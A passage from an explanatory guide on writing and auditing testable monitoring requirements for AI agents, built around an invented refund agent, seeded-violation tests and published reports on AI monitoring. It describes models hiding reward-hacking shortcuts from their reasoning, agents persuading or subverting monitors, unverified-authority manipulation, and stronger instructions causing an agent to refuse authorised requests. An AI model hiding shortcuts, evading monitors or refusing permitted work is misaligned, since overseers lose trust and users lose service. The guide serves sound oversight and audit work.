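5. The tester records when each flag appears, when a reviewer opens it and what the reviewer does.
6. Afterwards, the tester labels the cases in the records so that nobody counts them as real refunds.

The added harmless cases are deliberately difficult, so they can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic. Reviewers have to judge the flags on real runs to estimate that rate. If they reject 200 flags in a month, the false-alarm rate is about 1%. The number of seeded violations limits how precisely the detection rate can be measured.

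Test cases lose their value when the people who tune the monitor know them. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to plant synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic improved the monitor, and Apollo then tested the improved version on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the improved monitor caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. These new misses are a reason to repeat old tests after every change.

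### What AI companies report

AI companies already run seeded tests on the monitoring of their own agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines what these companies publish about the results. Offline monitoring reviews an agent's actions after it has taken them. An AI model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones, then people judge the flags and decide how to respond. To test this process, the companies construct transcripts of harmful actions and check whether the monitor flags them.

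The study found published information from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that outsiders could not judge how effective either system was overall. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged the constructed transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. That is reassuring only if the employees were good at finding violations, and Anthropic's experiment with the testers gives some reason to doubt that they were.

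GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of test transcripts that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the time between an attack and its detection. The retailer could report the same figures. Suppose it plants 100 violations as a test. The quick check flags 90, the careful check passes 80 of those to a reviewer, and the reviewer escalates 60. The retailer could truthfully claim that its monitor detects 90% of violations, but 40 of the 100 would have led to no action. If the monitor covered only 95% of runs, the share of violations escalated would fall from 60% to 57%.

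Finally, GovAI recommends that the constructed attacks resemble real ones, since the other figures mean little otherwise. The choice of cases can matter a lot. Anthropic's full check missed 5.7% of 1,000 constructed attempts to send data outside, compared with 17% of the real dangerous actions. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so realism may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company that published only the 5.7% figure would have misled its customers.

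### Whether written reasoning is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace may include this text. If the refund agent writes "the parcel arrived on time, but the customer is upset, so I will record a delay and pay €40", the reviewer has found a violation that the refund call alone would not reveal. It is harder to know what to conclude when the reasoning looks innocent.

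Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains evidence that innocent-looking reasoning can be misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well on a task without doing it properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

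According to the passage of Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts could have found at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

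Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the shortcuts were in training tasks, so the 36.4% is not an estimate for agents that issue refunds. But a retailer usually can't find out what pressures shaped its model's reasoning during training, so it can't assume the model would mention a violation.

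It may be better to keep the agent's own text from the monitor. Anthropic removes it so that the agent can't persuade the monitor that an action is safe, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. When Anthropic put the agent's messages and the tools' results back in, the monitor did worse on the test of real dangerous actions. When given only the tool calls, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

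The retailer couldn't copy this design exactly, because a monitor that judges refunds for late deliveries needs the delivery date, which comes from a tool result. The monitor could get the date directly from the carrier.

A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, which may reveal a model's intentions even when its actions look harmless. The actions may also reveal intentions that the model keeps out of its reasoning. Anthropic describes monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary.

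A monitoring requirement should therefore put actions first and treat the model's reasoning as a supplement. A €340 refund without approval is a violation whatever the model wrote beforehand, so if the payment company's ledger shows one, the retailer should not close the case just because the reasoning looks innocent. The retailer should also investigate if the reasoning contains a plan to break a rule, even when every action passed its checks.

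## Writing a monitoring requirement that can be tested

The €250 limit applies to the refund agent, while a monitoring requirement applies to the retailer, which must detect and respond to violations of the limit. If the agent pays out €340 without approval and the retailer flags the refund in time, the monitoring has worked even though the agent broke its limit. If every violation also counted as a monitoring failure, the retailer would have a reason not to look for violations.

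### The parts of a requirement

A monitoring requirement for the €250 limit might read like this (the wording and numbers are invented):

> Each calendar month, the retailer must check every refund that its refund agent or a sub-agent issues. Within one hour of payment, it must flag any refund that takes an order's total refunds above €250 without an earlier approval covering that total. It must keep the payment company's ledger, the approval log and the flags for 24 months. The auditor will compare the ledger with the approval log for the whole month and check whether each refund that lacked a required approval was flagged on time. The one-hour limit does not apply during up to 12 hours of monitor downtime a month, if the retailer logs the outage and checks the affected refunds within a day.

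It has eight parts, and leaving any of them out causes a different problem.

| Part | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The retailer | The retailer and the agent's builder each say it was the other's job |
| Agents and events | Every refund by the agent or a sub-agent | The retailer checks the main agent while a sub-agent sends the money |
| Property | Unapproved refunds get a flag | Stored traces that nobody reads count as monitoring |
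| Threshold | All of them, within an hour | A monitor that flags one in three passes |
| Period | Each calendar month | The retailer picks a good week, or hides a bad one in a yearly average |
| Evidence | Ledger, approval log and flags, for 24 months | The auditor arrives in June and finds that March is gone |
| Test | The auditor repeats the comparison | One auditor interviews the manager, another recalculates everything |
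| Exceptions | Logged outages, up to 12 hours a month | Staff explain away every miss, or one short outage fails a careful company |

A framework needs to set the period and the threshold together. If it let the retailer miss 0.5% of refunds over a year, the allowance would be 720 of 144,000, so recording could fail completely for almost two days and the retailer would still pass. If it applied the same threshold monthly, the allowance would be 60 refunds, or about three and a half hours without recording.

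*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a shorter list for checking what companies say about their agents. Before anyone looks at a record, the company must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records to be used and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that "a person approves every external email". The testable version is much narrower. It covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, and it allows one approval to cover several documents. Anyone who rewrites a vague promise to make it testable should expect the result to be narrower too.

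Naming the fields in advance also matters. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the records lack one field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. Zhao found such a gap in an IETF draft on agent identity. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum and still record a refund call without the amount.

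Drafters also have to decide what happens when a record is missing. Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. If the firm lost an hour of its approval log in a storage migration, an email from that hour is undecidable because it may have been approved. Kainan and Hershman's (2026) design for AI-written software, in *Agentic process evidence*, is stricter and keeps a change out of production if its record is missing or unverifiable.

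It seems fairest to leave the verdict on the refund open but fail the retailer on the evidence clause. Otherwise, the retailer would be better off losing an embarrassing log than handing it over.

### AGT.8.1 rewritten for the refund agent

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* makes continuous monitoring compulsory in AGT.8.1 but leaves the 13 measures suggested there optional. Its introduction lists delayed incident response among the risks of poor monitoring, yet AGT.8.1 contains no deadline.

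If the retailer were a government agency, its version might look like this. The first four rows come from the compulsory wording and the other 13 from the optional list. Unless a row lists a different value, the period is a calendar month and the retailer keeps the evidence for 24 months. All the numbers are invented.

| DTA's clause, shortened | Requirement for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Monitor individual agents continuously | Check every refund and outgoing message against written rules within an hour, with separate results for each agent and version |
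| Their interaction with the environment | Include requests to the payment company and the carrier, and messages to customers |
| Ongoing testing | Plant 100 violations in the live system each quarter |
| The entire agentic system | Apply the same checks to every sub-agent, and review how often employees reject a refund |
| Monitoring responsibilities | Name one person and one deputy for each check |
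| Goal drift | Each week, compare the refund rate with that of an accepted month, and explain any difference above three percentage points within two working days |
| Alignment between agents' goals | Flag every charge that both the refund agent and the subscriptions agent refund |
| Rules and permitted scope | Flag every unapproved refund that takes an order above €250, and every call to a tool outside the agent's list |
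| Unexpected behaviour or outputs | Have staff decide 100 random cases again, and investigate if they disagree with the agent on more than five |
| Processor use, token use and delays | Alert staff within five minutes if the typical reply takes more than 30 seconds |
| Sequence of actions and interactions between agents | For every refund above €250, check that the approval came first and trace the payment back through each sub-agent |
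| Interaction between agents, tools, memory and environment | Match the payment ledger with the traces every day, and explain each difference within two working days |
| Error messages and fallback | After two failed refund calls, pass the case to an employee, and flag any third attempt |
| Misuse of tools, injection and poisoning | Include 20 messages that try to trick the agent among the planted violations, and flag at least 18 |
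| Conflicts between agents | If two agents propose different outcomes for an order, hold it until an employee decides, within one working day |
| Memory | Each week, try to retrieve one customer's data during another customer's run; any success is a failure |
| Changes in the environment | Record each change to the model, instructions, permissions or refund policy before it takes effect, and repeat ten planted cases that day |

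The clause on processor use and delays was the easiest to rewrite because it needed only numbers, but it is also the least useful for finding an unapproved refund.

Goal drift was the hardest to write a testable requirement for. The agent could begin to refund persistent customers and refuse polite ones while the refund rate stayed at 60%, and the weekly comparison would not detect the change. Staff might notice it in the 100 cases they decide again. Neither check can measure the agent's goals, so a requirement to measure them could not be met with these checks.

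### Eight model requirements

A company with several agents needs requirements it can reuse. The eight below are illustrations, and no standard contains them in this form. The strict version is for the refund agent, and the light version is for a second invented agent that answers product questions and can read only the shop's public pages.

| Requirement | The refund agent passes if | The product agent passes if | Test |
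|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The inventory lists every agent with payment credentials and every channel it can use | The inventory lists the agent and its permissions | Compare the inventory with accounts, keys and actual permissions |
| Completeness | 99.9% of the month's ledger refunds, and all above €250, appear in the traces | 95% of the conversations that the web server counts appear in the traces | Match the traces with the outside record in both directions |
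| Attribution | Every recorded refund leads to an agent version and a person with authority | Every answer leads to an agent version | List records with a missing or expired link |
| Integrity | Every hourly hash matches the copy that an outside party holds | Nobody can edit or delete an entry | Recalculate the hashes, or try to change an entry |
| Time to detection | Flags appear within an hour for 85% of planted violations | Flags appear within a week for 70% | Subtract the time of the action from the time of the flag, and count misses as late |
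| Detection rate | The monitor flags 90 of 100 planted violations a quarter, and at least half of each kind | It flags seven of ten a year | Count the flags on planted cases that reviewers can't recognise |
| Review of flags | Someone who can stop the agent decides 95% within four hours and the rest within a day | An employee decides all of them within five working days | Compare the times, then have a second person decide 20 closed flags again |
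| Reconstruction | Staff explain five refunds within one working day | Staff explain one conversation within a week | Choose cases from the outside record and check the explanation against it |

Some details in the table are easy to get wrong. A violation that the monitor never flags has no detection time, so an average detection time would exclude it and make the monitor look better than it is. The auditor should use the payment ledger, not the traces, to select which refunds to reconstruct, because some refunds may be missing from the traces.

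The completeness test also depends on the outside record. The agent's log could list the same approved refunds in two different months even if, in one of them, the agent also sent an unapproved refund that the log omits. An auditor who reads only the log cannot tell the two months apart, so no analysis of the log can justify concluding that every refund had approval. Zhao proves this in general, and it holds even if the retailer signs and hash-chains every entry.

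In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28. *AI Agents Under EU Law* likewise concludes that companies must check the state of the affected system rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did.

### Published requirements that come close

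Nian and colleagues define the measures that most closely match the table as a whole. These cover the share of relevant actions in the record, the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility, and the strength of protection against changes, on a scale from none to signed records. They treat detection time as useful information but set no threshold for it, so a company can meet their definition of auditability while taking months to find a violation. That makes sense for judging whether an audit is possible, but a monitoring requirement needs a deadline for detecting violations.

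The card industry's data security standard has a close equivalent for attribution. Requirement 10.2.2, as reproduced by WithPCI, lists six details for each log entry, including the user, the time, and whether the action succeeded. The test is to interview staff, then examine the logging configuration and the log data. The list doesn't include the person who approved a payment, so the retailer would have to add that.

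Control E015 in AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, shows why the test matters. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, the control makes logging mandatory, with a check every 12 months, and lists a screenshot of the logging code or configuration as typical evidence. A screenshot taken in January would not show whether logging stopped in February.

The other rows correspond more loosely to existing guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions, but gives no time limit. In AGT.1.2, DTA recommends human review at key stages but does not state how many cases to review or how soon.

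### Setting the thresholds

A threshold should depend on how much harm a violation does and whether anyone can undo it. The refund agent issues about 17 refunds an hour. Suppose a software update disables the limit check and the retailer can tolerate about 85 refunds before someone stops the agent. The retailer then has five hours to stop it, which the table divides into one hour for the flag and four for the review. If the average refund doubled in value, the retailer would have a reason to halve the five hours.

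This calculation works for money that the retailer can recover or afford to lose. But if an action could cause harm that can't be undone, such as emailing one customer's address to another, the check has to come before the action.

Checking an action before it runs can add very little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a program that examines each tool call before it runs. The program, which some of them developed, blocked all 48 attacks in a constructed test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, and with one message per run, the retailer would hold about 240 harmless messages a month, which would take 20 hours to review. The fixed rule on data owners and recipients should hold fewer harmless messages.

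The product agent gets light thresholds because it reads only public pages and the shop can correct a wrong answer. Read-only access alone would be a poor reason for light thresholds, because an agent that can read customers' orders can disclose those orders in a reply even if it can't change anything. Such an agent needs the strict check on outgoing messages.

Published levels can be too coarse for this purpose. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of 191 testable requirements from the software security organisation OWASP, has three levels that companies choose between according to risk. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data, so both of the retailer's agents would fall under it.

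Chance also affects the results. A monitor that catches 90% of violations in the long run has only about a 58% chance of flagging at least 90 of 100 planted ones. The chance is about 99% for a monitor that catches 95%, and about 10% for one that catches 85%. A monitor therefore needs a long-run rate nearer 95% to pass a threshold of 90 reliably, and drafters should account for this when they set the threshold.

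Nobody has good evidence on where to set these thresholds. Nian and colleagues leave them to each deployment and state that they have no empirical guidance on setting them. The retailer should base its initial thresholds on the harm involved, write down its reasons, and revise the thresholds after the first few incidents.

Companies will game whatever the requirement measures. The retailer could plant only obvious violations, or close flags within four hours without reading them. A fixed 90% detection threshold also allows the monitor to miss the same kind of violation every time. If ten of the 100 planted cases are split refunds, the monitor can miss all ten and still score 90%.

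The table limits these tricks by setting a minimum for each kind of harm, having a second person re-decide closed flags, and taking totals from records that the retailer doesn't write. Cheating is still possible, but it takes more effort and leaves evidence, whereas a company under a general duty to "monitor" can monitor poorly and still comply.

Small firms can fairly complain about the cost of some of the eight requirements, but not all. A shop whose agent issues 120 refunds a month could have an employee check each one against the payment ledger in about four hours, at two minutes each, and would not need a statistical monitor. Planted tests and hash chains are harder for a small firm because they cost nearly as much to set up for 120 refunds as for 12,000.

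The agent's builder could develop those once for all its customers, but each shop would still have to test its own connection to the payment company. If even that costs too much, the agent can prepare refunds for an employee to send.

A company that passes eight numerical tests may look safer than it is. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a record can meet the literal terms of a logging duty and still fail to support human oversight. The retailer could pass its test on refunds above €250 while its agent misleads customers about their rights, if nobody listed that harm.

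Publishing the requirement next to the result would give customers a specific claim to question, such as "The monitor flagged 93 of 100 planted refund violations from January to March", instead of a general one such as "our agents are monitored".

### What to fix and what to leave open

Each organisation has to set its own limits, such as the €250, but if a standard leaves every value open, companies can choose values that require nothing of them. Requirement C9.4.3 of the OWASP standard is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can test this, but a company that changes its credentials every ten years would pass if it had written that schedule down.

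The text should therefore set whatever a company would be tempted to weaken: the meaning of terms such as "violation", the longest permitted deadlines, the shortest retention period, the source of the totals, and the treatment of missing records. The company knows its own business better, so it can fill in blanks for the harmful actions, the rule for each, the money limits, the people responsible, and any deadline shorter than the maximum. NIST's control catalogue already uses such blanks.

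On that basis, DTA could replace AGT.8.1 with something like this:

> Before each year begins, the agency must list the actions each agent could take that would cause harm and, for each action, write a rule that a person can apply to records. It must check every such action against its rule within *a period the agency sets, up to 24 hours*. At least once a month, it must compare these actions with a record that neither the agent nor its operating team writes, and explain every difference. At least twice a year, someone outside that team must plant violations, and the agency must report how many the monitoring caught. If a required record is missing, the agency has failed to keep evidence.

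An agency whose agent drafts meeting notes might list a single action, such as sending the notes to someone outside the meeting, while one whose agent pays benefits would have a much longer list. Both could follow the same text, which is why DTA wrote it in general terms. The requirement for a record that the operating team doesn't write follows Zhao's advice that standard setters should ask for a named second writer for every class of consequential action in each deployment.

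Many agencies would probably choose a 24-hour deadline without thinking about it, so the agency should have to justify each value before the period starts and keep a record of the old value whenever it changes one. An auditor could then challenge a 24-hour deadline for an agent that makes 400 payments a day.

### Turning requirements into automated tests

If a requirement contains a number, a program can often check part of it. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system that looks for gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, compares a company's stated log retention period with the Act's six-month minimum. This check is simple, but it won't detect a company that states 12 months and deletes its logs after two months.

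Testing an agent's behaviour is harder, because customers can phrase a request in endless ways. On 2 June 2026, Microsoft released ASSERT, an open-source program that generates such tests from a written requirement. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes the steps:

1. An AI model expands the requirement into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, which people can correct.
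2. ASSERT generates test messages and whole conversations, varying conditions such as the type of request, the customer and the available tools.
3. It runs these cases against the real agent and records the full trace.
4. A second model judges each trace against the list, and gives its reason and the action that decided the verdict.

In August, Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* applied this to a demonstration agent for banking support. Under the written requirement, the agent needed verified authorisation before reading or changing the data of any customer in a sensitive category, such as VIPs.

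The tests showed that the authorisation check worked but covered only deposit accounts. The builders had added loans, brokerage and client records later, and those services never called the check. On a fixed set of 72 test messages, the agent did something forbidden in 8% of cases. Stronger instructions to the model reduced this to 6%, a difference of no more than about two cases. A single fixed rule that looked up the customer's risk category for every service reduced it to zero without blocking legitimate requests.

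The retailer could easily make the same mistake. If it attaches the €250 approval check to the refund tool and later gives the agent a tool for issuing store credit, tests written for refunds would still pass, but a €340 credit would go out without approval. Test cases generated from a broader requirement ("no customer receives more than €250 without approval") would be more likely to find the gap.

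In the bank agent's second failure, people pressed it to act by claiming authority that nobody had verified. No field in the data separated these requests from legitimate ones, so Microsoft couldn't write a fixed rule. Microsoft tested the original agent, the agent with stronger instructions, and the agent with a separate AI classifier on 120 new cases. The agent did nothing forbidden with either the stronger instructions or the classifier. But with the stronger instructions, it mishandled 47% of the cases that tested permitted behaviour, for example by refusing an authorised request. The original agent and the agent with the classifier each mishandled 27%.

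If the bank's requirement had limited only forbidden actions, both fixes would have passed and nobody would have had a reason to prefer the classifier. A requirement for the refund agent should likewise limit the share of valid refunds the agent refuses. Most shops would not accept even the better result, 27%.

These figures come from generated cases on a demonstration agent, so they are not failure rates for real banks. The judges can also be wrong. Microsoft found that they typically agreed with human reviewers 80 to 90% of the time, while human reviewers agreed with one another about 90%. Microsoft also warns that vague specifications still produce vague tests and that an ASSERT result is not a compliance certification. A fixed rule should again decide the verdict for the €250 limit.

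ASSERT tests the agent, so a good score doesn't show whether the retailer's monitoring works. But each failed case produces a trace of a realistic violation, which the retailer can use in a seeded test of its monitoring.

Real violations can also become permanent tests. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes another open-source tool, RAMPART, for turning incidents and findings from simulated attacks into tests that run automatically when developers change the software. If the monitor missed a split refund in May, the retailer could add that case to its tests and rerun it after every update, alongside new cases that the developers have not seen.

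## Auditing whether the monitoring works

The retailer can plant violations in its systems and publish how many it caught, but customers and regulators have to trust the retailer's count. An auditor repeats enough of the work to judge whether the count is right. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors of AI developers start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. This approach draws on auditing in other industries.

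In the invented audit below, the retailer claims that its monitoring of the refund agent met the eight requirements throughout November 2026. The auditor starts with the inventory, because any agent not listed there would be left out of every later test.

### Checking the inventory and the design

The auditor asks the payment company for a list of every credential that could issue refunds from the retailer's account in November. The refund agent, the subscriptions agent and the customer service staff have one each. The fourth, `svc-returns-pilot`, belongs to a trial agent that a developer built in August and never registered, so it isn't in the retailer's inventory. It issued 31 refunds in November. The inventory therefore covers only two of the three agents that can pay out money, and the retailer fails the coverage requirement. Matching the refund agent's 12,000 refunds would not have revealed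 this, because that total covers only the refund agent's credential.

An undeclared agent could also use the staff account, which would add nothing to the payment company's list. The auditor can look for refunds issued from that account a second or two apart, or when nobody was on shift.

AI companies have had coverage gaps too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside test that found some training runs unmonitored. OpenAI has since extended its coverage, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training as well as deployment.

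The auditor inspects the design by reading the monitor's rules and following one refund from the customer's message to the closed flag. In this audit, the rules are correct, but the monitor checks only the agent's traces, so it can't flag a refund missing from them. Auditors often stop when they find a design fault like this, but continuing is worthwhile here because the retailer needs to know how many refunds went unchecked.

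The auditor also obtains every version of the rules that was in force during November, with dates, because someone could have raised the limit from €250 to €2,500 for a week and then put it back.

### Matching 12,000 refunds

The auditor gets the ledger directly from the payment company, since a spreadsheet from the retailer could already be missing problematic entries. A program then looks up each refund number in the traces and compares the amount and the order number. Comparing only the total counts would not be enough, because if the traces lacked 60 refunds and listed 60 others twice, both counts would still be 12,000.

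The program finds a match for 11,940 refunds:

`completeness = 11,940 / 12,000 = 99.5%`

The retailer requires 99.9%, which allows 12 missing refunds, but 60 are missing, so the control fails. The auditor checked every refund rather than a sample, so the 99.5% result has no margin of error. The control also fails because three of the missing refunds were above €250, and the requirement allows none of those to be missing.

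The auditor also checks the traces against the ledger. The traces contain 11,958 refund calls that the payment company appeared to accept, and 18 of them have no match in the November ledger. The agent sent 14 of these just before midnight on 30 November, and they appear in the December ledger. (Refunds sent late on 31 October likewise appear in the November ledger, so the auditor also needs the traces from the last hours of October.) The payment company first accepted the other four and later rejected them, so four customers are still waiting for money that the agent told them it had sent.

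### Looking for a common cause

Sixty missing refunds could share one cause or have 60 separate ones. To find out, the auditor divides all 12,000 refunds into groups and calculates what share of each group is missing.

| Grouped by | Group | Refunds in the ledger | Missing from the traces | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Above €250 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| | €250 or less | 11,400 | 57 | 0.5% |
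| Time | 18 November, 14:00 to 17:00 | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| | All other times | 11,949 | 9 | 0.08% |
| Network address | The agent's server | 11,991 | 51 | 0.4% |
| | Any other address | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The share of refunds lost at each size matters more than the count. The software lost small and large refunds at the same rate, although 57 of the missing ones were for €250 or less.

The time of day explains 51 of the 60 unrecorded refunds. The retailer's release record shows that version 3.3 of the agent went live at 14:00 on 18 November and that staff went back to version 3.2 at 17:00. To confirm the cause, the auditor has the builder run version 3.3 on a test system, where it issues a refund without recording it. The auditor should then check whether the subscriptions agent received the same update.

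The retailer might ask to exclude those three hours. It would then have 9 missing refunds out of 11,949, or 99.92% completeness, and would pass. The auditor should refuse unless the requirement contained such an exception before November began.

The other nine refunds are probably the more serious finding, even though they would fit within the allowance of 12. They fell on nine different days, and the payment company's access log shows that the requests came from a developer's laptop. Either the developer was running a copy of the agent outside its server, or someone used the agent's credentials to pay out money by hand. The auditor can't tell which from these records and has to investigate.

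### Checking that nobody changed the records

November has 720 hours, so the outside party that stores the retailer's hourly hashes should have 720 of them. The auditor gets the hashes directly from that party and recalculates the chain.

All the copied hashes match in this audit, but those from 14:00 to 17:00 on 18 November are identical to one another. The log therefore gained no records in those three hours, although the ledger lists 51 refunds. With a simple alert for two identical hashes in a row, the retailer could have noticed the problem by 15:00.

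The auditor should also check the software that displays the records. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that if AI systems may act as adversaries, people should treat their transcripts as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as critical to security. A viewer may shorten long fields or hide unusual characters, so the auditor should work from the raw files.

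This advice also applies to any AI model that the auditor uses to read the traces. A customer might write "a supervisor has already approved this refund" in a complaint, and the model might accept this as fact. The auditor should take evidence of approvals only from the approval log.

### How many violations to plant

Suppose the monitor misses a share p of violations, and the planted cases are independent of one another. The chance that it catches all n of them is `(1 − p)^n`. The auditor wants enough cases that a monitor this poor would have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

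`(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05`

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by `ln(1 − p)`, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of tests:

`n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)`

For a miss rate of 5%, this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 tests. For a miss rate of 1%, it is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the auditor needs 299. If the monitor catches all 59, the auditor can report a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, because a monitor with a miss rate of 5% or more would catch all 59 less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular monitor's miss rate is below 5%.

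A perfect score is a demanding standard. A monitor that misses only 1% of violations has about a 55% chance of catching all 59, so nearly half the time a fairly good monitor would fail. The auditor can allow for some misses by planting more cases:

| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
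| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The auditor has to choose the column before the test. Suppose the plan was 59 tests with no misses, but the monitor misses one, and the retailer persuades the auditor to add 34 more tests, all of which the monitor passes. The result looks like a planned run of 93 tests with one miss allowed. But a monitor that misses 5% of violations would pass under this procedure about 7.5% of the time, because it gets two chances to pass.

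The retailer's requirement is much looser, since its monitoring only has to catch 90 of 100 planted violations. Catching exactly 90 supports only the claim that the monitoring misses fewer than about 16% of violations.

### When the test cases don't resemble real violations

The formula assumes that the planted cases are like a random sample of the violations that occur. GovAI attaches the same condition to the figures it wants AI companies to publish. Nobody has a list of all real violations to sample from, so the auditor can only approximate a random sample.

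The most obvious problem is tests that are near-copies of each other. A fixed rule that flags one unapproved refund of €340 will flag all 59, so the other 58 tests add almost nothing. The auditor would learn more from tests that use different amounts, split refunds, store credit, approvals for the wrong order and payments through a sub-agent.

Missing kinds of violation do more damage to the result. Suppose 30% of real violations involve customers who invent a late delivery, and no planted case does. After a perfect score on 59 tests of other kinds, the miss rate could still be just under 5% for those kinds and 100% for invented deliveries:

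`0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%`

The monitor could therefore miss a third of all violations, even though the auditor reported a miss rate below 5%. The auditor's report should name the kinds of violation tested and limit the claim to those. To support the 5% figure separately for four kinds, the auditor would need 59 cases of each, or 236 in all.

The auditor can easily check whether the planted cases look real by mixing them with real violations from earlier months and asking experienced reviewers to pick out the planted ones. If the reviewers do clearly better than chance, the monitor may be responding to the same artificial details they noticed.

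### Following flags and explaining refunds

The monitor raised 209 flags in November. The auditor takes this number from the monitor's own output because the reviewers' case system contains only 203, which means six flags never reached a person. A program can compare the times for the other 203, and the auditor then has a second person decide some of the closed flags again without seeing the first decision.

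The retailer's requirement calls for 20 of these second decisions. If all 20 agree with the first decisions, the auditor can rule out an error rate above about 14%, which is weak support for a claim that staff handle flags properly. Fifty-nine would give stronger support and take about five hours.

Harm can continue even when a flag is reviewed quickly. In an OpenAI incident that Rein links to, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another 2.5 hours. An auditor who measured only the time until review would have missed those 2.5 hours.

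The auditor then chooses five refunds from the ledger and asks staff to explain each within a working day: what the customer asked for, what the agent consulted, which rule applied, who approved the payment and what the agent told the customer. It makes sense to pick two at random, the largest of the month, one from the three hours without traces and one of the nine from the laptop.

Staff can find the amount and the approval for the refund from the three hours, but not the policy passage that the agent retrieved. Someone who knows the business could easily write a plausible account without that passage. The auditor should ask for the record that supports each statement in the account and treat any statement without one as a guess.

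The ledger contains no refusals, so the auditor also picks a few from customers' complaints and asks for the same explanation.

### Writing the findings

A finding should contain the requirement, the result, the cause if the auditor knows it, and the effect. For completeness, it might read like this:

> The retailer failed the completeness test for November 2026. It had to record 99.9% of refunds and all those above €250. It recorded 11,940 of 12,000 (99.5%) and missed three above €250. Version 3.3 of the agent stopped recording for three hours on 18 November, which accounts for 51 of the missing refunds. The other nine came from a developer's laptop, and the retailer has not explained them. The monitor reads only the traces, so it checked none of the 60 missing refunds.

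The approval log is a separate record, so the auditor can still check whether the three large refunds were approved. If that log were also missing those hours, the auditor could not reach a conclusion about the refunds.

The retailer will probably respond to the findings by saying that it has fixed the problems. The auditor should report that response separately from its own results until it has tested the fixes. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) does this for the test at OpenAI. It reports that OpenAI told METR it had patched every vulnerability METR identified that affects OpenAI's production safeguards, and that METR has not evaluated that claim.

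### What access the auditor needs

No single company can give the auditor everything these steps require.

| What the auditor needs | Who can grant it |
|---|---|
| Traces, rules, flags, approvals and interviews with staff | The retailer |
| The ledger, the access log and the list of credentials | The payment company, with the retailer's consent |
| The recording code and a test system | The agent's builder |
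| Confirmation of when the model behind a name changed | The model provider |
| The hourly hashes | The outside party that stores them |

The retailer should write this access into its contracts before it buys the agent, while the builder still wants the sale.

Two METR projects show how much an audit's conclusions depend on the auditors' access. In the OpenAI test, according to Rein and Kaufman, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had three weeks' access to OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's prompts and configuration details, and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They could therefore estimate what fraction of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and examine whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitoring.

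By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. A reviewer who sees only a report can find a weak argument or a missing measurement, but can't discover that the monitor was off for three hours.

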